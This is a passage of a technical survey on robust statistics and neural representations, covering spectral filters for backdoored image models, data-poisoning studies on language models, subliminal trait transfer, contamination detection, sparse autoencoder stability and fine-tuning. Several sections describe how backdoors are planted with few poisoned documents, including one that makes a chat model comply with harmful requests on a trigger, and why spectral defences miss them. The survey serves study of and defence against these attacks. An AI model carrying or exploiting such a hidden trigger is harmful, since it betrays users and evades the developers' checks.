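The bad points don't have to look unusual either. Suppose each has the value 1 in all 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate is then one standard deviation from the mean, and each point's length is √10,000 = 100, which is typical of a clean point. Checking individual coordinates or lengths would not find these points. Yet they move the mean by 1 and the coordinate-wise median by 1.3, so the median does slightly worse in this case.

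But the bad points all lie in the same direction. Along that direction the clean points have a variance of 1, and the bad points raise the variance of the whole sample to about 100. More generally, moving the mean far also creates a direction of unusually high variance. To move the mean by δ, a share ε of the points must lie about δ/ε away on average, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance in that direction.

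Robust statisticians use this fact to filter data. They find the direction of greatest variance, remove the points furthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has much more variance than clean data should have. If they tolerate an excess variance of 1, the remaining bad points can move the mean by at most about √ε, or 0.1, regardless of the number of dimensions. The method requires knowing roughly how much clean data vary and having enough points to estimate the variance in every direction.

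### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied this kind of filter to the representations of networks with backdoors. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, after adding 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a wrong label. The networks classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, like a network trained on clean data, but assigned between 74% and almost 100% of marked images to the attacker's class.

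For each label, Tran and colleagues took the representations R(x) of all training images with that label, subtracted their mean, and found the direction v of greatest variance. Each image's outlier score is its squared distance from the mean along v. They removed the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as they assumed were poisoned, and trained a new network from scratch.

The filter left at most 10 poisoned images in 14 of the 16 runs in the main comparison. The retrained networks misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network never trained on poisoned images. The filter missed the most images, 57 of 250, in the run where the backdoor had worked least well.

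The same filter failed on raw pixels, because a small mark changes an image far less than clean images differ from each other. During training, the network learns to respond strongly to the mark because the mark predicts the label so well, and this separates the marked images from the others in the representation. This also explains why the weakest backdoor was the hardest to filter out.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the two groups if

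‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images with a given label, ε is the poisoned share of that label, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the two means must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 1% about 24. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they made no effort to find the best constant. When they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the variation among clean images, the filter still left at most 6 poisoned images.

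Attacks can still succeed at low poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the filter to models of computer code, reports that every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Where triggered images end up

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured how a trigger changes the representation just before the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 1%. The trigger reduced the distance between the mean representations of the nine other classes and the mean of the target class from 5.1–6.2 units to 1.1–1.8 units. Triggered images had 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of clean images from the same class. Adding the trigger to images of the target class moved their mean by 1.9 units, so triggered images seem to form compact clusters near the target class instead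 of blending into it.

Granziol relates this to *neural collapse*, the tendency of a network with almost no training error to give all images with the same label nearly the same final representation. Since the poisoned images carry the target label, training pulls their representations towards those of the target class. The trigger therefore changes the representation as well as the answer. Images from nine different classes end up in one small region, whereas in the Waterbirds networks the bird was still easy to decode from the representation. A probe would be needed to measure how much of the original class is still decodable here.

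The triggered images lie closer to the centre of the target class than many clean members of that class do, which could make them harder to detect. Granziol did not try the filter of Tran and colleagues but a different spectral test, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change. In a simplified model called kernel regression, this curvature equals

(r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in output)²

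where r is the distance between a triggered input and the poisoned training examples, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If r is much smaller than ℓ, the backdoor can have its full effect while the curvature almost vanishes. In the image experiments, too, backdoors worked at poison fractions too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature. Granziol concludes that spectral methods cannot detect some backdoors, but the proof covers only this test, and a filter on the representations might still find them.

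Granziol also tried a defence that penalizes the model's sensitivity to the pixels. With 2% of the data poisoned, making the penalty ten times stronger cut the attack's success rate from 82.1% to 6.6% and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training for five times as long with the stronger penalty raised accuracy to 79.1%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to 70.7%.

Some attacks use no trigger. In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker makes imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training images so that the network misclassifies one particular test image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 such attacks on pictures of planes with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the rate varied widely between attacks. About 59% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer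 than 40% of trials.

Xu and colleagues found that an image is harder to attack if networks trained on clean data classify it correctly from early in training and from many different initializations. For some target classes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified images and 94% of the time on the least consistently classified ones. Such an attack affects a single prediction and does not show up in overall accuracy, so they recommend identifying the most vulnerable images in advance and protecting those.

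### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes the effect of a few bad documents. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

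The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was about equally effective on the largest models, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest.

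Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It did not switch without the trigger, even after a similar phrase. In a third, they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. It still refused them otherwise, and its scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of a model fine-tuned without poison. Here, too, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

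Souly and colleagues suggest that clean data dilutes the poison so little because a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples, and larger models learn from fewer examples. It probably also matters that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it rarely makes the model unlearn the response. Clean data did slowly weaken the German backdoor when training continued for at least 1,700 further steps.

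These results are a problem for methods that assume a fixed ε. If an attacker needs about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset, ε falls towards zero as datasets grow. Earlier work had assumed, for instance, that attackers control 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as were needed, so a defence with a detection threshold of 0.1% would miss the attack.

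Robust estimation theory does not help much either, because it bounds only the average error over clean data. A bound of order ε is strong when ε is 0.0000016, but a model can satisfy it and still produce gibberish every time it sees the trigger, if the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data.

Spectral filtering also becomes harder, because a group's contribution to the variance is proportional to its share of the data. The condition of Tran and colleagues requires the mean of a poisoned group making up 0.00016% of the data to lie about 1,900 standard deviations from the clean mean, compared with 11 for a group making up 5%. Their guarantee for finite samples also requires the number of poisoned examples to exceed the dimension of the representation multiplied by a logarithmic factor, up to a constant. That is unlikely to hold with 250 documents and a representation of several thousand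 dimensions. Poison that fails these conditions can still be detectable, and a search for rare phrases followed by strange text might find it. But methods that look for a shift in the whole dataset have very little signal to detect.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may take more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

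### Subliminal learning

Training data can change a model's features even when the data seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" language model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than such numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats more frequently than before.

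Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So, to a first approximation, learning to imitate the teacher on numbers cannot move the student away from the teacher's weights, which include the changes that produced the teacher's preference for cats. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would not apply.

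In the experiment with the cat instruction, however, the teacher and student have the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this case in terms of activations in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compute the average difference between the teacher's activations with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. This gives a *steering vector*, a direction that one can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also compute the average shift that fine-tuning on the numbers causes in the student's activations.

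The teacher's and student's vectors became closely aligned during training. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no alignment, with a cosine of about 0.1. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed over half of the effect. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer when their vectors could steer the original model. The vectors for four animals could not steer it, and those preferences did not transfer.

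On this account, the numbers carry a direction that corresponds to a love of cats only because the student already represents cats that way. Most of the numbers may not matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced the transfer to a few *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removed most of the effect.

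Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small addition to its weights. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After fine-tuning with the model's usual system prompt, a student included "wolf" in up to 50% of its answers about animals, compared with 9% originally. When they removed the system prompt for the test, the figure was at most 13%.

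In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a shared starting point by comparing many students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

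| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
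| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger, especially in Pythia. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training for so long that the student also became worse at ordinary text. A shared start did not consistently strengthen the effect when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from sampled numbers. Part of the preference then passes through the probabilities of the animal names themselves, which filtering the text does not remove.

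Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So the signal can lie in the frequencies of the numbers, in their order and context, or in both, depending on the model.

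Testing a student only for the teacher's own trait can miss changes in related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between 30 favourite colours and found that related colours also became more likely, sometimes more so than the teacher's own colour. Inspecting the student's weights may be a better check than reading the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait without access to the training data by comparing the LoRA update with directions for words in the original model.

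### Toxic data can make toxicity easier to separate

Unwanted data can make a feature easier to find and control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter language models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for toxic content. They trained two models at each share of 4chan posts, from 0 to 25% of the total.

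Li and colleagues base their hypothesis on the fact that feature directions cannot all be perpendicular if a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They define the *entanglement* of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, moving the activations by one unit along the first also moves them by 0.8 along the second. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in training were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

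Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell toxic statements from harmless ones, using the activations of each attention head in the language models (a component that moves information between positions in the text). Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the model trained with none, but more heads had very accurate probes. These heads matter most for removing toxicity, because steering shifts the activations of a few heads along the directions their probes learned.

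Without steering, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text. With steering, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of 4chan data increased, so the least toxic model was a steered one trained on a moderate amount of toxic data. More toxic data made toxicity easier to decode but also increased its influence on the model's ordinary behaviour, so an improved probe score alone would have been a misleading sign of safety.

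4chan differs from cleaned web text in more than toxicity, including its slang and short replies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of toxicity. The language-model experiments also do not measure entanglement directly, so better probes are only indirect evidence that the toxicity direction became more separate from the others.

### Traces of memorized test items

A developer may not know whether test items have leaked into a model's training data. Many detection methods examine the model's output, for example by checking whether it assigns unusually high probability to the text of a question. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaRA* that this is unreliable after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers rather than training it to predict text. Their method examines the model's activations instead.

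For each question, LaRA generates similar questions and makes copies with key information blanked out. It then computes three quantities at every layer. The first is how far the representation moves when the key information is removed, compared with the same shift for the similar questions. The second is the cosine between that shift and the average shift of the similar questions. The third is how much the representation varies when the blanked question is reworded, again compared with the similar questions. LaRA expresses each quantity as a deviation from questions known to be clean and averages the results over all layers. The representations of memorized questions tended to move further when information was removed, to move in an unusual direction, and to vary less under rewording.

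Gwak and colleagues tested three models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each model, they compared 30 problems from its training data, used as stand-ins for leaked test items, with 30 problems from a 2026 competition. The table gives the probability that a random training problem scores higher than a random new one, so 0.5 is chance. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to the model, and Self-Critique is an earlier method based on the model's output.

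| Model | LaRA | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Eurus | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| OLMo | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

With only 30 problems of each kind, these figures have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so LaRA is clearly better than chance only for LIMR. For Eurus, both output-based methods did better than LaRA, although combining LaRA with Self-Critique raised the score to 0.73. At a 5% false-alarm rate, LaRA detects 46% of the training problems for LIMR, 19% for Eurus and 4% for OLMo.

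The score may also partly reflect differences in style or difficulty, because the new problems all come from one competition and the training problems come from other sources. Gwak and colleagues' further training of two models provides some evidence on this, because it exposed the models to the same 30 problems again. If LaRA detects memorization, its scores should rise with this training. They did for Eurus, from 0.63 to 0.68 and then 0.70, but for LIMR they fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.81. A better test would compare problems from the same source, with a random half left out of training.

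## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

A linear probe can find a feature only if someone has thought of it and labelled examples of it. To list a network's features without labels, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the kind of dictionary-learning network that Bangachev and colleagues used to compare models. Each entry in its dictionary, called a *latent*, is a candidate feature. A second SAE trained on the same activations often finds different latents, so the list is not necessarily complete or unique, and one can't reliably check whether a feature survives a shift by looking for its latent.

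### How the training works

The researcher runs a frozen language model over a large body of text and saves the activations h at one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used 5 to 50 million activation vectors from web text, and later work often uses hundreds of millions or more. The SAE then computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

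Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that this latent contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. There are many more latents than dimensions, for example 16,384 latents for activations of 768 numbers, but σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the original design σ is a ReLU, and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, discourages the use of many latents at once. A *TopK* SAE has no such penalty; it keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

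The dictionary is large because of the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with only a few present in any one piece of text. But the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so it cannot distinguish between two dictionaries that do equally well on both. The 2023 paper contains an early hint of this problem. As α increased, sparsity rose and reconstruction accuracy fell smoothly, with no kink in the curve to suggest one correct number of active features.

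### Matching latents between runs

The latents in an SAE are in arbitrary order, so a researcher comparing two SAEs must first match their latents. The researcher computes the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This gives a result for each latent, unlike CKA, which gives one score for a whole layer.

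Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, computed one pairing from the decoder directions and another from the encoder directions, the rows of W_enc. They call a latent *shared* if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, and an *orphan* otherwise. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46°, is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero.

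The SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Increasing the dictionary size or the number of active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

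Many orphans are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Each run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

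Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents with TopK SAEs, and they argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. The two results are compatible, because an average of 0.80 can include many near-perfect matches and a sizeable minority of latents without a close match.

### What the unstable latents contribute

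Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how stable individual latents are (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

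They then set randomly chosen latents to zero and fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less than half as often. Even so, removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing stable ones did far more damage. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

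Stable latents therefore carry most of the signal on ordinary text. But rare inputs have little weight in an average over ordinary text, so a latent that contributes little to that average could still matter if a distribution shift makes those inputs common.

### A plane without preferred axes

An unstable latent may belong to one of many equally good ways to divide up a region that every run finds. Suppose a network represents the direction a cow faces as a point on a circle, and cows face every direction equally often. One dictionary has three latents in the plane of this circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. One or two of them are enough to reconstruct any point on the circle. For example, the point for a cow facing 60° is the sum of the unit vectors at 0° and 120°.

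Another dictionary has its latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. It needs only one latent for the cow facing 60° but two for a cow facing 0°. Averaged over all cows, the two dictionaries are equally accurate and equally sparse, so the loss cannot favour either. Yet each latent is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.7 would count all six as orphans. Both dictionaries span the same plane, and a probe for any facing direction would work equally well in both cases. (An SAE's simple encoder could not compute these strengths exactly, but rotating the encoder along with the dictionary would still leave the average error unchanged.)

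The tie disappears if the cows face only 0°, 120° or 240°. The dictionary with latents at those angles then needs one latent to represent each cow, while the rotated one needs two. So the data can determine whether a latent is reproducible, even if the network stays the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic activations built from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs better than chance.

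In GPT-2 also, the main directions among one run's unstable latents described other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own. But these latents effectively fill about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in any set of directions, so agreement between runs on such a subspace is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a possible mechanism but have not proved that it explains every unstable latent.

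In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more stable, which fits this account less well. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was the more crowded about 82% of the time. Matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-best candidate, so the matches were not accidents of density. The result suggests that crowding alone does not cause instability, but it leaves open what the unstable latents are.

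### Training length and sparsity

Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of two other seeds. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most of the latents at k = 256 were never active, and of those active often enough to evaluate, only about 16% were stable. A likely reason is that Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions. With 256 latents active at once, the description is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations.

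Longer training makes more latents stable, up to a point. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues found that 15% of the latents they could clearly label were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

How an SAE enforces sparsity also matters. The table shows some of the other results for GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

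| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Better reconstruction often comes with more instability, but not always. The two SAEs in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, yet the JumpReLU SAE has only a third as many unstable latents as the other.

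Two runs that learn similar dictionaries may still activate different latents on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. In TopK SAEs with k = 40 on Pythia-160M, they found that matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active latents on a given token were the same.

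### Changing the training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With as few as 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B almost as well as the reference. But for a variant of TopK, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's latents have stabilized. Even SAEs trained on identical data might not match much better, since Paulo and Belrose found little overlap between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

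Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, an SAE trained on a random part of the data will agree with one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. The circle of cows violates the second assumption, so more data of the same kind would not help there.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every cow in the data stands on grass, a single latent for "cow on grass" reconstructs the activations as well as separate latents for the cow and the grass would, and more sparsely. An SAE trained on such data could therefore merge a core feature with a spurious one, even if the network represents them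 separately. Training the SAE on data in which the two features sometimes occur apart might help it separate them.

The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines a direction in the activations of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, that controls whether the model refuses a request. An SAE trained on the model's activations for web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable latents. One trained on the same model's activations for chat data did better and also contained more useful latents for steering refusals.

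Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, claim that training an SAE on text unlike anything the model has learned to handle creates "fake features", latents that misrepresent what happens inside the model. They propose training the SAE on text the model generates. For Pythia-2.8B, two SAEs trained on such text with different seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13 to 22% for three datasets of instructions and answers. But for Pythia-1.4B, self-generated text was nearly tied with two of the three datasets. Ordinary web text gave more stable dictionaries than self-generated text in four of five other models.

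The direct evidence for fake features is also weak. Cho and colleagues count a latent as fake if it is active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. Training SAEs on text the model itself had generated reduced the share of such latents in five of seven models. But this definition would also include latents that are active on a large share of all text, and latents that accurately describe how the model processes nonsense. The results are stronger evidence for matching an SAE's training text to its intended use than for the idea that unfamiliar text creates false features.

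### Choosing a latent on one dataset

A latent can also fail on new data when the dictionary stays fixed. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched published SAEs with 131,000 latents for any that indicate whether a question is answerable. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with 90% for a linear probe on the activations.

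They then tested the same latents on other questions about passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with missing variables, and questions about the ages of famous and unknown people. At the later of the two layers they examined, several latents worked well on the equations and a few on the questions about people, but all did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The SAE for the earlier layer had latents that worked on the equations, the yes-or-no questions and the questions about people, but they were not the ones that did best on SQuAD. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other questions.

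Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual way of choosing latents, by accuracy on one dataset, fails even when good ones exist. It has the same weakness as ERM, because a latent tied to that dataset's kind of unanswerable question can score as well as a more general one. But the model may also have no single feature for answerability. A latent that works for questions about people may represent fame instead. The linear probes also transferred unevenly, so the dictionary may not be the only problem.

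Transfer is easier in some tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE latents to detect toxic text in English. These classifiers also worked in other languages with a moderate loss of accuracy, but classifiers trained in the target language did best.

### Making dictionaries more stable

One simple remedy is to penalize large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²) to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Because they also fixed the length of every decoder direction, the penalty affected only the encoder. Among latents that had not collapsed, the share found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

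But about 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, which an ordinary SAE with fewer latents might also achieve. Steering with a latent succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE, because they had no valid description to judge the steering by. If steering had failed for all of those, the rate would have been 8%.

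In Jedryszek and Crook's baseline, under 2% of latents were stable, far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found in the same language model. Lim and colleagues used half as many latents and compared only decoder directions, whereas Jedryszek and Crook also required the encoder directions to match. Percentages of stable latents are therefore hard to compare between studies.

Nelson and colleagues changed the architecture to allow negative strengths, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. On Pythia-160M, this raised the number of active latents that two runs had in common from about 23 to 31 out of 40. When they also added a more powerful encoder and a penalty that pushes latents that are active together towards right angles, the codes became almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. On Pythia, that combination had the lowest reconstruction error, but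 only about 22 of the 40 active latents matched between runs.

Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs first. If the aim is only to identify the stable latents, Lim and colleagues' method takes less compute. It predicts stability from six statistics of a single run, including crowding and average activity, and ranks a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time.

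### Telling the dictionary from the network

In the seed experiments the network stays fixed, so all the instability comes from the SAE. A feature missing from one dictionary may still be decodable with a probe, relate to the target as before and affect the network's output. The chat model contained the refusal direction regardless of which text the SAE was trained on.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a case where SAEs fail even when their latents are trained on the correct answers. Suppose the training data contain cows with fences and fences on sand, but never cows on sand. In a toy version of this problem, SAEs failed on the new combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few latents separately for each input, recovered all three features, so the activations contained the information and the failure was in the SAEs.

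Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found a similar loss with real images. They trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from DINOv2, a large vision model, and fitted linear classifiers to the latents. These classifiers were 0.5 to 3.6 points more accurate than classifiers on the raw activations when tested on new photographs, sketches and unusually hard photographs. But on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images, they were 66.3% accurate, compared with 75.2% for the raw activations. The SAE must therefore have made some of the useful information harder for a linear classifier to use.

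The opposite mistake is to attribute structure to the network when it comes from the SAE. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the training objective alone can explain several odd patterns in SAEs, such as a general latent splitting into more specific ones. The conditions Dorrell derives for an optimal dictionary held on the SAEs' training data but failed increasingly as the data became less similar to it. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still received convincing automatic descriptions, but few of them reappeared across seeds, so an interpretable latent is not necessarily something the network has learned.

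Comparing the SAE dictionaries of two networks, or of one network on two datasets, requires a baseline from repeated runs under the same conditions. If SAEs trained on one network with two different seeds share 30% of their latents, then a 30% overlap between two networks is no evidence that the networks differ. A 10% overlap would be evidence of a difference, provided that the SAEs had the same size, sparsity and amount of training. Applying one fixed dictionary to both sets of activations avoids differences between seeds, but it requires checking the reconstruction error on both, because a latent can stop activating when the dictionary no longer fits the data.

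## Which features persist through fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a pretrained network by continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which changes the training distribution. The loss no longer includes the old data, so it does not penalise losing features that only the old data required. Some of these features still survive, depending on which directions the new data cover and how the last layer is initialised.

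### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing freezes the representation and trains only a new last layer. Full fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialized last layer and trains all the layers together. Full fine-tuning was usually more accurate in-distribution but less accurate out-of-distribution.

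They explain this with a linear network that computes v·Bx, where B produces the features and v is the last layer. For an input x with correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

The gradient grows with the error, and a random last layer makes large errors, so the features receive large gradients early in training. Because the gradient contains the factor xᵀ, the feature matrix B changes only along directions that occur in the new data. If every training input is perpendicular to some direction u, then Bu does not change.

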